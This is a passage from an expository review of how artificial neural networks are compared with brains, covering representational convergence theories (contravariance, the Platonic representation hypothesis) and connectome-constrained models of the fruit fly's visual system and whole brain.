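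They also recommend mapping in both directions, as one would between two brains. Mapping from brain to model can expose features that only the model has, because brain activity cannot predict them. One test compared a topographic network, trained with both a functional objective and a constraint on the spatial arrangement of its units, with networks that lacked the constraint. Regression from model to brain barely separated them, but regression from brain to model separated them strongly and favoured the topographic network with a moderate constraint. A weakness of mapping from brain to model is that a recording of only some neurons may not predict a feature that the whole brain area represents.

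Another approach limits how many of a model's units the regression may use. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, used a penalty to select from 5 to 1,000 units for each macaque neuron, then predicted the neuron's responses from those units alone with ridge regression. The difference in score between trained networks and a network with random weights was generally larger when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the random network's score approached that of an ordinary trained network only when the regression could use hundreds of units, which suggests that part of the random network's usual score comes from the regression's flexibility.

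Limiting the units doesn't always help. When Thobani and colleagues tried sparse regression on human fMRI data, it predicted other people's responses less accurately and was worse at telling brain areas apart. A handful of predictors may be too few for fMRI signals, which blend the activity of many neurons. Yerxa and colleagues mostly compared variants of AlexNet, so their results show that the method can detect an effect of training, but not that it can identify an architecture.

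### Testing by intervention

All these methods compare activity that the experimenter has only observed. Han and colleagues suggest choosing images that would make two architectures respond differently, much as controversial stimuli make models behave differently. For example, a network with only local connections and one with dense connections should differ in whether distant parts of an image affect each other. Han and colleagues also argue that researchers may have to check the brain's architecture separately, using standard neuroscience experiments with little guidance from the scores.

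Researchers can also use models to design images that drive real neurons as strongly as possible, as in studies cited by Feather and colleagues. When this works, it is good evidence that the model predicts responses correctly for images beyond those used to fit it. But it can't distinguish mechanisms that differ only in how they respond to internal changes, as those of Networks B and C do. To tell such mechanisms apart in a brain, researchers have to predict what will happen when they silence or stimulate particular neurons, then test that prediction.

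### Prediction as an aim in itself

A model that predicts brain activity by the wrong mechanism can still be useful. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* reports scores above 0.8 for models of the brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies and places. Researchers can use such models to screen far more images than they could show to a person in a scanner, then test the most interesting ones on people. Accurate models could also help with brain–computer interfaces, although Feather and colleagues note that matching the individual user may matter more there than matching people in general.

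Feather and colleagues also defend prediction as a route to explanation. Hand-built models with easily interpreted features have repeatedly failed to predict large-scale neural activity. When a network does predict it, researchers can inspect every step of the network's computation, which they can't do with a brain, so they can look for an explanation in the network first. And everyday perception involves so many variables that a few controlled experiments can test only a small part of it. Feather and colleagues compare the field today to the time when steam engines existed but thermodynamics did not.

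That defence works best if researchers then check the explanation in the brain, since the brain may not follow the same steps as the network. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains*, a high score may be enough for a predictive tool, but a claim that a model computes as the brain does needs stronger evidence, including causal tests. As vision networks grow more powerful, they could get better at predicting neural responses while working less like the brain.

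## Do hard tasks force different networks to the same solution?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Daniel Yamins argue that more capable networks should work more like brains. Their contravariance principle holds that, among networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike.

For example, a network can tell a circle from a square on a plain background by counting corners, comparing widths or in many other ways. Few of these methods would help it sort real photographs into a thousand categories. If evolution and training both had to solve the harder problem, they may have arrived at similar solutions, much as unrelated swimming animals evolved fins. Cao and Yamins also argue that neuroscientists should compare models and brains on demanding, natural tasks, because simplified tasks can be solved in ways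 that no brain uses.

The principle doesn't guarantee that solutions will be similar, because a task could have only two solutions, and those two could be completely different. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi try to address this by proving how closely two solutions must match.

### From similar layers to matching units

The theorems compare two networks, A and B, one layer at a time. For an input x, let z_A(x) and z_B(x) list the sums that the units in a layer compute before applying the activation function. The two layers are weakly aligned if

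z_B(x) = T·z_A(x) + a

for every input in the task. Here T is a fixed matrix that loses no information, and a is a fixed list of constants. Together they form an affine map. The layers are strongly aligned if each unit in A also has its own partner in B, whose sum is the same up to a constant factor. The two linear networks that add their inputs are weakly aligned but not strongly aligned, because one has the hidden activity (x₁, x₂) and the other (x₁ + x₂, x₂).

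Now suppose that two networks solve a task with an error of at most ε, and that they are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Then, in the earlier of those layers,

AxisAlign ≥ m(ε) / d.

AxisAlign is the fraction of A's units that have a partner in B, and d is the number of units in A's layer. A unit counts as used if its sum is above zero for some of the task's inputs and below zero for others, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. The term m(ε) reflects the task's difficulty. It is the smallest number of used units with which any network of this general design can keep its error within ε. For a layer of 100 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 80% have partners if the task requires at least 80 used units, but only 5% if five are enough.

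The activation function is essential here, since the linear networks match at both the hidden layer and the output without having matching units. Suppose instead that A has two ReLU units with the sums z₁ and z₂, and B has two with the sums z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. These two layers are weakly aligned. A ReLU's output bends where its sum crosses zero, so if z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ rises from −2 to 2, A's outputs bend only at z₁ = 0, while B's bend at −1 and 1. The next layer adds up these outputs, so its sums bend in the same places. No affine map can move a bend, so the networks can't be weakly aligned at that layer too. To be weakly aligned at both layers, their units would have to bend in the same places, which would make them the same units up to a constant factor.

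Real networks never align perfectly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version, which lowers the guarantee by a penalty that grows with the mismatch at the two layers. A penalty of 0.3, for example, would reduce the guarantee from 80% to 50%. But the penalty depends on a constant that they have not calculated for any standard architecture, so no one can yet use the theorem to calculate how many units should match in a given pair of real networks.

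### Working backwards from the output

These results assume that two neighbouring layers already align. The zippering theorems need a match at only one late layer, such as the output, and then work backwards:

1. At the late layer, the two networks compute the same values, up to an affine map.
2. Each network produces those values by adding up the outputs of the units in the layer before.
3. If neither network has redundant units, the two sums can agree only if they contain the same bends, apart from rare coincidences. The units in the layer before must therefore match.
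4. That layer is now aligned, so the same argument applies to the one before it.

The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in image-recognition networks trained from different random seeds. One network's sums predicted the other's well before each activation function, but the predictions were much worse after it and recovered at the next layer's sums. A graph of these prediction scores looks like the teeth of a zip.

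The rare exceptions include layers that cancel each other out, so that together they pass their input on unchanged. Two networks could contain such layers at different depths and still give identical outputs. Yamins and Nayebi proved that, in networks without redundant units, a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of producing an exception. Training doesn't choose weights at random, though, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it makes these exceptions more likely.

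The approximate version of zippering also weakens with depth, because the mismatch can grow with each layer back from the final one. If the mismatch could double at each of ten layers, the penalty, which depends on its square, could grow about a millionfold. A guarantee about the early layers would then require an extremely close match at the final layer.

### A language model and a brain

A large language model and a human brain both solve hard tasks, but the theorems also require networks without redundant units, similar architectures, an existing match at some layer and a shared task.

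Redundancy is difficult to judge. Braun and colleagues' digit network, whose hidden activity could be made to form elephant shapes, probably had far more units than it needed. *Contravariance Theory* argues that large language models may waste less of their capacity than their size suggests, since making them larger keeps reducing their error. It also speculates that evolution favours brains without redundant units because they save energy. Nobody has measured redundancy in language models or brains in the sense the theorems require.

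Huang, Singh and colleagues found that harder tasks made recurrent networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Yamins and Nayebi see this as consistent with their theory, because networks can perform the same computation with reordered, rescaled or redundant units. But Huang's group paired up the units before comparing weights, so reordering is an unlikely explanation. If the explanation is redundancy, the networks did not meet the conditions of Yamins and Nayebi's theorems.

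The theorems also place strict conditions on architecture. The main ones cover networks with the same number of layers and one of two activation functions, although extensions allow different depths. In transformers, units should match within the attention and feedforward parts of each block, but not necessarily in the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their results. Yamins and Nayebi expect similar results for recurrent networks, but they have not proved any for circuits of spiking neurons.

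The contravariance principle compares solutions within a given kind of network, so it doesn't imply that different architectures will reach the same solution. According to Whittington and Dorrell, ordinary recurrent networks learn to remember arbitrary sequences by storing the items in separate slots, as prefrontal cortex appears to. Recurrent networks with an added external memory instead learn to track their position in the sequence, much as the hippocampal system tracks position in space. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also reports that architecture limits convergence among world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will change.

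It is unclear which layers of a language model and a brain should match, because the model outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text, whereas the brain's output controls muscles. Even in vision, where the comparison is easier, fitted mappings from networks to inferotemporal neurons fall well short of the near-perfect match that the theorems require.

The tasks differ as well. People may predict words as they listen, but they also have to see, move and stay alive. Even a small change in a task can change the solution, as Whittington and Dorrell illustrate with a network that must separate two pairs of points. No straight line can separate the pairs in the first two dimensions, but they differ by a distance Δ in a third. When Δ is large, the network uses the third dimension and needs only two hidden units. When Δ is small, it uses four, one for each point.

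For now, then, the theorems are much more informative about two vision networks of similar design than about a language model and a brain.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on the same representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same reality.

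"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence: a network that must do many tasks has fewer workable solutions (the contravariance principle), larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

They also described an idealised world in which convergence is guaranteed. Each event in it produces exactly one image and one caption, and networks learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. Up to a constant, such a network gives observations a and b the similarity

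log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))].

The similarity between events a and b measures how often they occur together relative to chance. If each occurs 10% of the time and they occur together 5% of the time, the similarity is log(0.05 / 0.01) = log 5. Captions of these events occur together exactly as often as images of them, so a network trained only on captions also arrives at log 5.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a related theorem. If images and text depict the same world, and the training pairs in each link the same states of that world, a network trained on the images and one trained on the text reach solutions that differ only by a rotation. Ordinary language models don't train on such pairs, which may be why they match vision networks only partly. Training data can matter more than size for this match. The same paper reports that a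 text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the text accompanying 940 million web images, matched a vision network better (0.184) than a language model with 72 billion parameters did (0.154).

Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision with language, they used existing networks and 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they listed the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models overlapped more with vision networks, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared items out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

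### Testing the hypothesis

Similarity scores can rise without any convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider layers look more alike by chance on many measures. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled which image went with which caption and recalculated the scores. If 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.4, for example, a real score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.17.

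This correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place items.

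Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may share little more than a broad category with it. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with large collections. Given a photograph of a car, a vision network might now find cars in the same pose while a language model finds captions about the same make of car, so both choices can be reasonable without overlapping.

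The overlap stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always covering its nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories. Longer captions improved the match only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Originally, better language models matched vision models more closely, but the newest ones no longer followed this trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

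In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) used detailed captions written by people and found instead that the trend continued among newer models. A language model's score on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.66 with its match to vision models, but its mathematical ability showed no significant correlation. The overlap between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in each language model were enough to capture most of the match.

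These two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Herbst and colleagues also looked for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Their result therefore concerns the broad structure that Koepke and colleagues accept is shared. It supports continuing convergence at that level, but doesn't test the agreement on finer distinctions that disappeared in larger collections.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more basic objection that part of the match may come from spurious correlations rather than a shared reality. The shuffling test rules out some of these coincidences, but intervening in the networks gives stronger evidence.

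In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, which change in a layer's activity would most increase a model's tendency to produce that word. They used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's layer to another's, then tested the rotation on other words. In one experiment, they took the change that turns "dog" into "elephant" in a model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that accepts images, and added it to the activity evoked by a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered "elephant". The method also worked in both directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text.

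This is better evidence than a similarity score because it shows that corresponding changes have corresponding effects on what the models do next. It doesn't show that the models reached "dog" by the same steps.

### Does the convergence include brains?

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share the representation that artificial networks converge on, then larger models, models trained on more tasks and models that combine text with images should all match brain activity better. In vision, however, Linsley and colleagues found that greater accuracy has not reliably brought a better match.

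Chen and Bonner found, more encouragingly, that the dimensions vision networks share are also the most brain-like. Van Bree (2024) writes in *When neural network representations converge* that these dimensions might reveal what any system needs to solve the task efficiently, even if they make it harder to identify the brain's architecture by comparing networks. Some of the pattern also appears in untrained networks with random weights, so it partly reflects operations that the architectures have in common.

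Contravariance makes the stronger prediction that individual units should match. The best-known example is in early vision. Many V1 neurons respond to edges at a particular angle, and networks trained to label photographs develop similar units in their early layers without anyone designing them.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks that save energy to have matching units. Suppose two neurons must carry two independent quantities, x and y. A neuron that carries x − y would need constant extra firing to keep its activity from going below zero, so giving each neuron one quantity uses less energy. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a version of this for idealised networks with exactly as many units as underlying quantities. If two networks both separate the same quantities this way, their units should correspond.

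Zhou and Klindt tested a consequence of this idea in four vision models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They scored each unit's interpretability, meaning how consistently it responded to one kind of thing. They also measured its highest correlation with any unit in another model. In all 12 comparisons, more interpretable units tended to have closer matches. The pattern was weaker in three language models.

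They then compared 58 neurons from one macaque's inferotemporal cortex with 110 from another's, using responses to 3,200 images. The correlations between interpretability and the closeness of the match were small and not statistically significant (0.158, p = 0.099, in one direction and 0.135, p = 0.31, in the other). Because this experiment compared two monkeys, it provides no direct evidence that models and brains share units.

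Thobani and colleagues found that one-to-one matching was too strict even between the brains of two mice or two people. Recordings that sample only some neurons would miss many neurons' true matches, so this result doesn't refute strong alignment. But it means the clearest evidence for matching units comes from artificial networks, whose units researchers can record completely.

### What can differ despite convergence

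Sceptics can accept most of this evidence and still expect brains and networks to work differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models represented their inputs in similar ways but processed those representations differently to reach decisions. Their representations were most similar on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. This doesn't contradict the contravariance principle, which applies only to networks that solve the task. But it does mean that similar activity on a hard problem isn't enough to show that two models have found the same solution.

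This is compatible with Murphy and Brostow's experiments, in which changes carried over from one model to another. They measured the average effect of pushing a model towards a particular word, and two models could respond to that push in the same way yet use different reasoning to choose the word.

Networks that converge can also still behave differently on unusual inputs. For example, one network's metamers are often unrecognisable to other networks trained on the same task. This is consistent with the theorems, which only require networks to match on the task's own inputs. The functions f and g differ only because g has an extra unit that none of the original data activate. That unit is unused by the theorems' definition, so the theorems place no limit on what it does.

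## How is a network built from a measured wiring diagram, and does it predict activity?

Engineers chose the architectures of the networks discussed so far, so any resemblance to a brain has to come from the task and the training. A connectome-constrained network instead takes its connections from a measured wiring diagram, or connectome. Because each unit represents a particular neuron, researchers can compare the unit's activity with that neuron's without fitting a linear mapping first.

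### From brain slices to a connectome

To make a connectome, researchers chemically preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice with an electron microscope in enough detail to show individual synapses. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this proofreading as a major bottleneck, especially for the large, branching neurons of mammals. They estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

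The finished map shows which neurons connect and how many synapses each connection has. Electron microscopy reveals much less about the molecules that determine what a synapse does, and a dead brain has no activity to record, so a modeller has to get data on the neurons' physiology from other sources.

Most models of this kind are of the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. FlyWire, a map of the adult fly's central brain, contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, but many of the neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body are incomplete in the map. In September 2026, HHMI Janelia, Google Research and their collaborators published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

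### Building the fly's motion pathways

The most thoroughly tested model came before these complete maps. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal grid. Behind each facet is a column of neurons, and all the columns have much the same cell types and connections.

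Lappalainen and colleagues relied on this regularity because their data came from partial reconstructions containing 1,801 neurons in total. They worked out the typical wiring within and between neighbouring columns, then copied it across 721 columns. The resulting network had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Most of this network is extrapolated from a small measured region. The best data available at the time, from seven columns, suggested that synapse counts vary by about 10% between neighbouring columns, and the model omits this variation.

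Each model neuron has a single voltage, which changes according to

τᵢ·dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·ReLU(Vⱼ) + eᵢ.

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, Rᵢ is its resting level, and the sum is the total signal from every neuron j that connects to it. The last term, eᵢ, is the light reaching the neuron, which is zero for all neurons except photoreceptors. The time constant τᵢ sets how quickly the voltage responds. Many neurons in the fly's early visual system release their chemical signals gradually instead of firing spikes, and the ReLU is a simple approximation of that release.

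The weight of each connection is the product of three numbers:

wᵢⱼ = sign × synapse count × strength per synapse.

The sign is +1 if the connection excites the receiving neuron and −1 if it inhibits it. Lappalainen and colleagues took most signs from measurements of which genes each cell type uses to make and detect neurotransmitters, and guessed the transmitter for a minority of types. The synapse count comes from the connectome, so only the strength per synapse is unknown. This strength is the same for all connections between a given pair of cell types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five between another Mi1 and T4, but five synapses from a different cell type could be stronger or weaker than five from an Mi1.

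For example, suppose a neuron has a resting level of 0.5 and two inputs. One input has ten excitatory synapses of strength 0.02 and a voltage of 1.5, so it contributes 10 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.3. The other has five inhibitory synapses of strength 0.04 and a voltage of 1, so it contributes −0.2. If the inputs stay constant, the neuron's voltage settles at 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds, it covers about 63% of the distance to that value in the first 50 milliseconds. A neuron with a longer time constant lags further behind its inputs. The circuit needs such lags to compare what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago.

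### From two billion parameters to 734

The model has one time constant and one resting level for each cell type, and one strength for each of the 604 pairs of types that connect. One very large neuron, CT1, behaves like separate units in two layers of the visual system, so it counts as two types. This gives 65 + 65 + 604 = 734 free parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many there would be with fewer assumptions:

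| Assumption added at each step | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of the same type share parameters, and the wiring repeats across columns | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 measured pairs of cell types connect | About 55,000 |
| Synapse counts fix the relative strengths within each pair | 734 |

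The largest reduction comes from the regular anatomy of the fly's eye, a regularity that many brain areas lack. The last two steps come from the measured connections and synapse counts, and together they reduce the number more than 500-fold.

Sharing parameters by cell type doesn't require repeating columns, though. In the study's published *Peer Review File*, Lappalainen and colleagues estimate that a similar model of the whole fly brain would have about 38,800 free parameters, compared with nearly 17 billion if any neuron could connect to any other. This assumes that neurons of the same type have the same properties.

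### Learning to see motion from an animated film

The researchers set the 734 parameters by training the network to estimate optic flow, which is the direction and speed of movement at each point in an image. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film whose optic flow is available for every frame after the first. They converted each frame to greyscale and reduced it to 721 brightness values, one per column.

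A second, smaller network, the decoder, estimated the flow from the activity of 34 cell types. It received the activity at only one moment at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing two moments, so the fly network had to make that comparison itself. Gradient descent adjusted both networks together to reduce the error, while the signs and synapse counts stayed fixed.

The researchers never fit the network to recordings of neural activity, but they used knowledge of what the circuit is for as well as its wiring. A referee objected to a sentence in the draft abstract that credited the predictions to measurements of connectivity alone, and Lappalainen and colleagues changed it to say that the model predicts the activity underlying a *specified* computation.

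The researchers trained 50 networks with the same wiring, presenting the film clips to each in a different random order and with different random alterations. The networks ended up with different parameters. None estimated the flow especially well. An ordinary convolutional network with over 414,000 parameters was much more accurate, but its units do not correspond to particular neurons in a fly.

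### Comparing the predictions with real neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the trained networks with results from 26 earlier experimental studies. They first simulated flashes of light and dark. Some neurons, called ON cells, respond more strongly when the light gets brighter, and others, called OFF cells, when it gets darker. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types in the model was ON or OFF. The median prediction across the networks was right for all 32, and the network with the lowest task error was right for 30.

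The next test used moving edges. Real T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, labelled a to d, and each subtype prefers one of the four cardinal directions. The networks correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are direction-selective and that their main input neurons are not. The researchers estimated that 19 cell types receive the lopsided input from several columns that a motion detector needs, but the networks predicted direction selectivity in only 12 of them, so this wiring alone was not enough to make a model neuron direction-selective.

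The predicted mechanism also agreed with experiments. T4c, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from its own column and slower inhibition from the column above. Suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one column to the next, and the inhibition is delayed by 50 milliseconds. When a bright edge moves up, it excites T4c first, and the inhibition arrives 100 milliseconds later, too late to cancel the response. When the edge moves down, it reaches the upper column first, so the delayed inhibition arrives at the same time as the excitation and suppresses it. Voltage recordings from real T4 cells show this kind of suppression. Some calcium-imaging studies also found that motion in the preferred direction boosts the response beyond what the separate inputs would produce, but neither the model nor the voltage recordings show that effect.

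At a referee's request, Lappalainen and colleagues also simulated silencing the neurons that supply T4c and compared the results with 2017 experiments on flies. In both the model and the flies, silencing Mi1 abolished T4c's response, silencing Tm3 weakened it, and silencing Mi9 had no effect. T4c still responded in both when Mi4 was silenced, but the response lasted longer only in the model. This kind of test separates Network B from Network C in the cat example, and the model did well on it. But the comparison was qualitative and used only the networks whose T4c cells already had the correct tuning.

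The model made other mistakes. In many of the networks, T5 cells responded to moving bright edges, which real T5 cells do not do, and only three of the four T5 subtypes responded more strongly to dark edges than to bright ones. Networks with the best-performing type of solution also predicted that a small flash would raise the voltage of Tm4, an input to T5, but the flash lowers the voltage of real Tm4 cells. One referee suggested that the T5 errors might come from the training, since the decoder relied mostly on T4 and training therefore did less to correct errors in T5.

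The model also makes predictions that nobody had tested when the study appeared, including that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion by a route that bypasses T4 and T5. Lappalainen and colleagues told the referees that unpublished recordings from another laboratory showed hints of motion selectivity in TmY3, but that the situation was more complex.

### Removing the wiring or the training

To find out which components mattered, the researchers trained more sets of networks, leaving out some of the measurements and fitting the missing values during training. They also tested networks with the full wiring but random parameters, training only the decoder.

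| What the network had | ON or OFF preference | Whether a cell is direction-selective | Which direction it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, with random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| No synapse counts, with training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| No signs, with training | Poor | Accurate | Poor |
| Signs and connected cell types, but not which individual cells connect, with training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |

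The 32 correct ON and OFF preferences are therefore limited evidence for the method, because the fly network didn't need training to predict them. One can largely work them out by following the signs of the connections along the pathway. For example, light makes photoreceptors release histamine, which inhibits the L1 cells they contact, so L1 is an OFF cell. The preferred directions of T4 and T5 are much stronger evidence, because the networks predicted them accurately only when they had the full wiring, signs, synapse counts and training.

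Lappalainen and colleagues also trained the network to reproduce its visual input instead of estimating motion, and it then predicted neural responses no better than a network with random parameters. This dependence on the task limits where the method can work, because for many brain areas nobody knows the task as precisely as for the fly's motion pathways.

Accurate predictions also required detailed knowledge of cell types, but not of every subtype. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not make the predictions worse. Grouping all cells only as excitatory, inhibitory or mixed made the predictions about as poor as those from random parameters.

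Among the 50 networks with the full wiring, those that estimated motion better also better predicted the direction selectivity of T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. But in Linsley and colleagues' comparison of image-recognition networks, the most accurate networks had become worse at predicting neurons' activity. One possible reason is that the fly networks could improve only by making better use of the fly's own connections, while the image-recognition networks could improve in ways that no brain uses.

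### Three solutions for one cell type

The wiring and the task together did not lead to a single answer. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 networks by how their T4c cells responded to film clips, they found three clusters:

| Behaviour of T4c | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| Has no preferred direction | 5.357 |

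The task error is the average distance between the estimated and true motion at each point. The correct cluster had the lowest error, but it was only 0.4% lower than that of the cluster with the opposite preference. An experimenter who knew nothing about real T4c cells would have had only a weak reason to choose the correct cluster.

The two direction-selective clusters differ because of two inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell. The networks with the wrong direction had these preferences reversed, so a bright edge triggered the delayed inhibition from the other side and suppressed the response to upward motion. As in the lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated, more than one set of parameters worked with the same wiring, but here the alternatives also predicted different activity.

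A single recording can therefore help identify the preferences of other cell types. If an experimenter knows that T4c prefers upward motion and keeps only the networks that match, those networks also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. One referee called the need for such recordings a potentially serious limitation because they may be hard to obtain in less familiar circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that recordings are always useful, and that without the connectome a researcher would have no short list of hypotheses to test. The method greatly reduces the number of possible mechanisms, but researchers still need to record from the brain.

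### When does wiring determine activity?

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the brain's sparse wiring helps, because a map with few connections has few connection strengths to fit and may allow fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this idea with a teacher–student test, again using artificial networks in place of the brain.

The teachers were networks with six hidden layers of 128 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each unit could only excite or only inhibit others, as most neurons do. The researchers removed connections until a chosen percentage remained, and made 25 teachers for each percentage. Each student had the same connections as its teacher, with the same ones excitatory or inhibitory, but started with random strengths and learned the same task. The researchers measured the correlation between the activity of corresponding units in teacher and student across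 10,000 images.

The median correlation fell from 0.85 with 10% of the possible connections to 0.38 with 80%. Between two layers of 128 units, those densities mean fitting about 1,600 and 13,000 connection strengths, respectively. When the student also received an estimate of each strength, with errors of up to 50%, the median correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

A referee questioned both results. In the second experiment, training penalised the student for moving away from the estimated strengths, so the student's closeness to its teacher is unsurprising. In the first experiment, units in a densely connected layer are nearly interchangeable, so the student could learn its teacher's mechanism with the units in a different order. Comparing units at matching positions would then give a low correlation. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that experimenters can identify real neurons by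 their shape and gene expression as well as their connections. They also dropped the result for fully connected networks, where connections cannot identify a unit.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the students had no shapes or genes that could be used to match their units to the teacher's. The low correlation at 80% may therefore exaggerate how much the mechanisms differed. The high correlation at 10% is more informative, since mismatched units would have lowered it. It shows that sparse wiring and a known task can largely determine the activity of individual units when the model's equations are correct. They were correct here because theteacher and students used the same ones.

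The fly model falls between the two experiments because its synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types, but not how strong those connections are compared with connections between another pair of types.

### A whole brain with one free parameter

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach that involved no training. They modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Without input, each neuron's voltage drifts back to a resting value of −52 millivolts. If incoming signals raise it to −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The spike raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, depending on the firing neuron's predicted neurotransmitter, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between the two. All neurons share the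 same electrical properties, which came from earlier studies of flies. The only free parameter is the effect of a single synapse.

No neurons in the model fire until someone activates some of them. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that detect sugar and watched which others began to fire, in particular MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis to feed. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight of them could activate MN9. Flies need five of the ten types to extend the proboscis in response to sugar, and silencing three of those five in the model reduced MN9's firing by more than 20%.

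They then tested new predictions in living flies, using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. They activated 106 cell types one at a time:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Always predicting "no extension" would have been right 87% of the time, because most types have no effect on the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more informative, since 10 of the 11 were correct even though only 14 of the 106 types triggered the movement.

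The model also predicted the effects of silencing neurons. It predicted that six cell types were necessary for responding to water and that five others were not, and tests in flies confirmed five of the six and four of the five. It correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons whose role in feeding was unknown would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis, but would not prevent it when the sugar was strong. In a separate circuit that controls how flies clean their antennae, it correctly predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons would strongly activate a particular cell and another group would not, even though both connect to it directly.

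Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Excluding the screen of 106 cell types, 84% agreed. Many of these tests were interventions, so they provide better evidence about mechanism than a similarity score. But they mostly concern whether a neuron has an effect, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model to get absolute firing rates right.

The model failed to predict that activating a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding movements in real flies. Phantom may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but the model's neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting one changes nothing unless something else is exciting it. The model also failed to predict the role of Usnea, a neuron that probably signals with neuropeptides, slower chemical messengers that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do poorly in any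 circuit that depends heavily on constant inhibition or on chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

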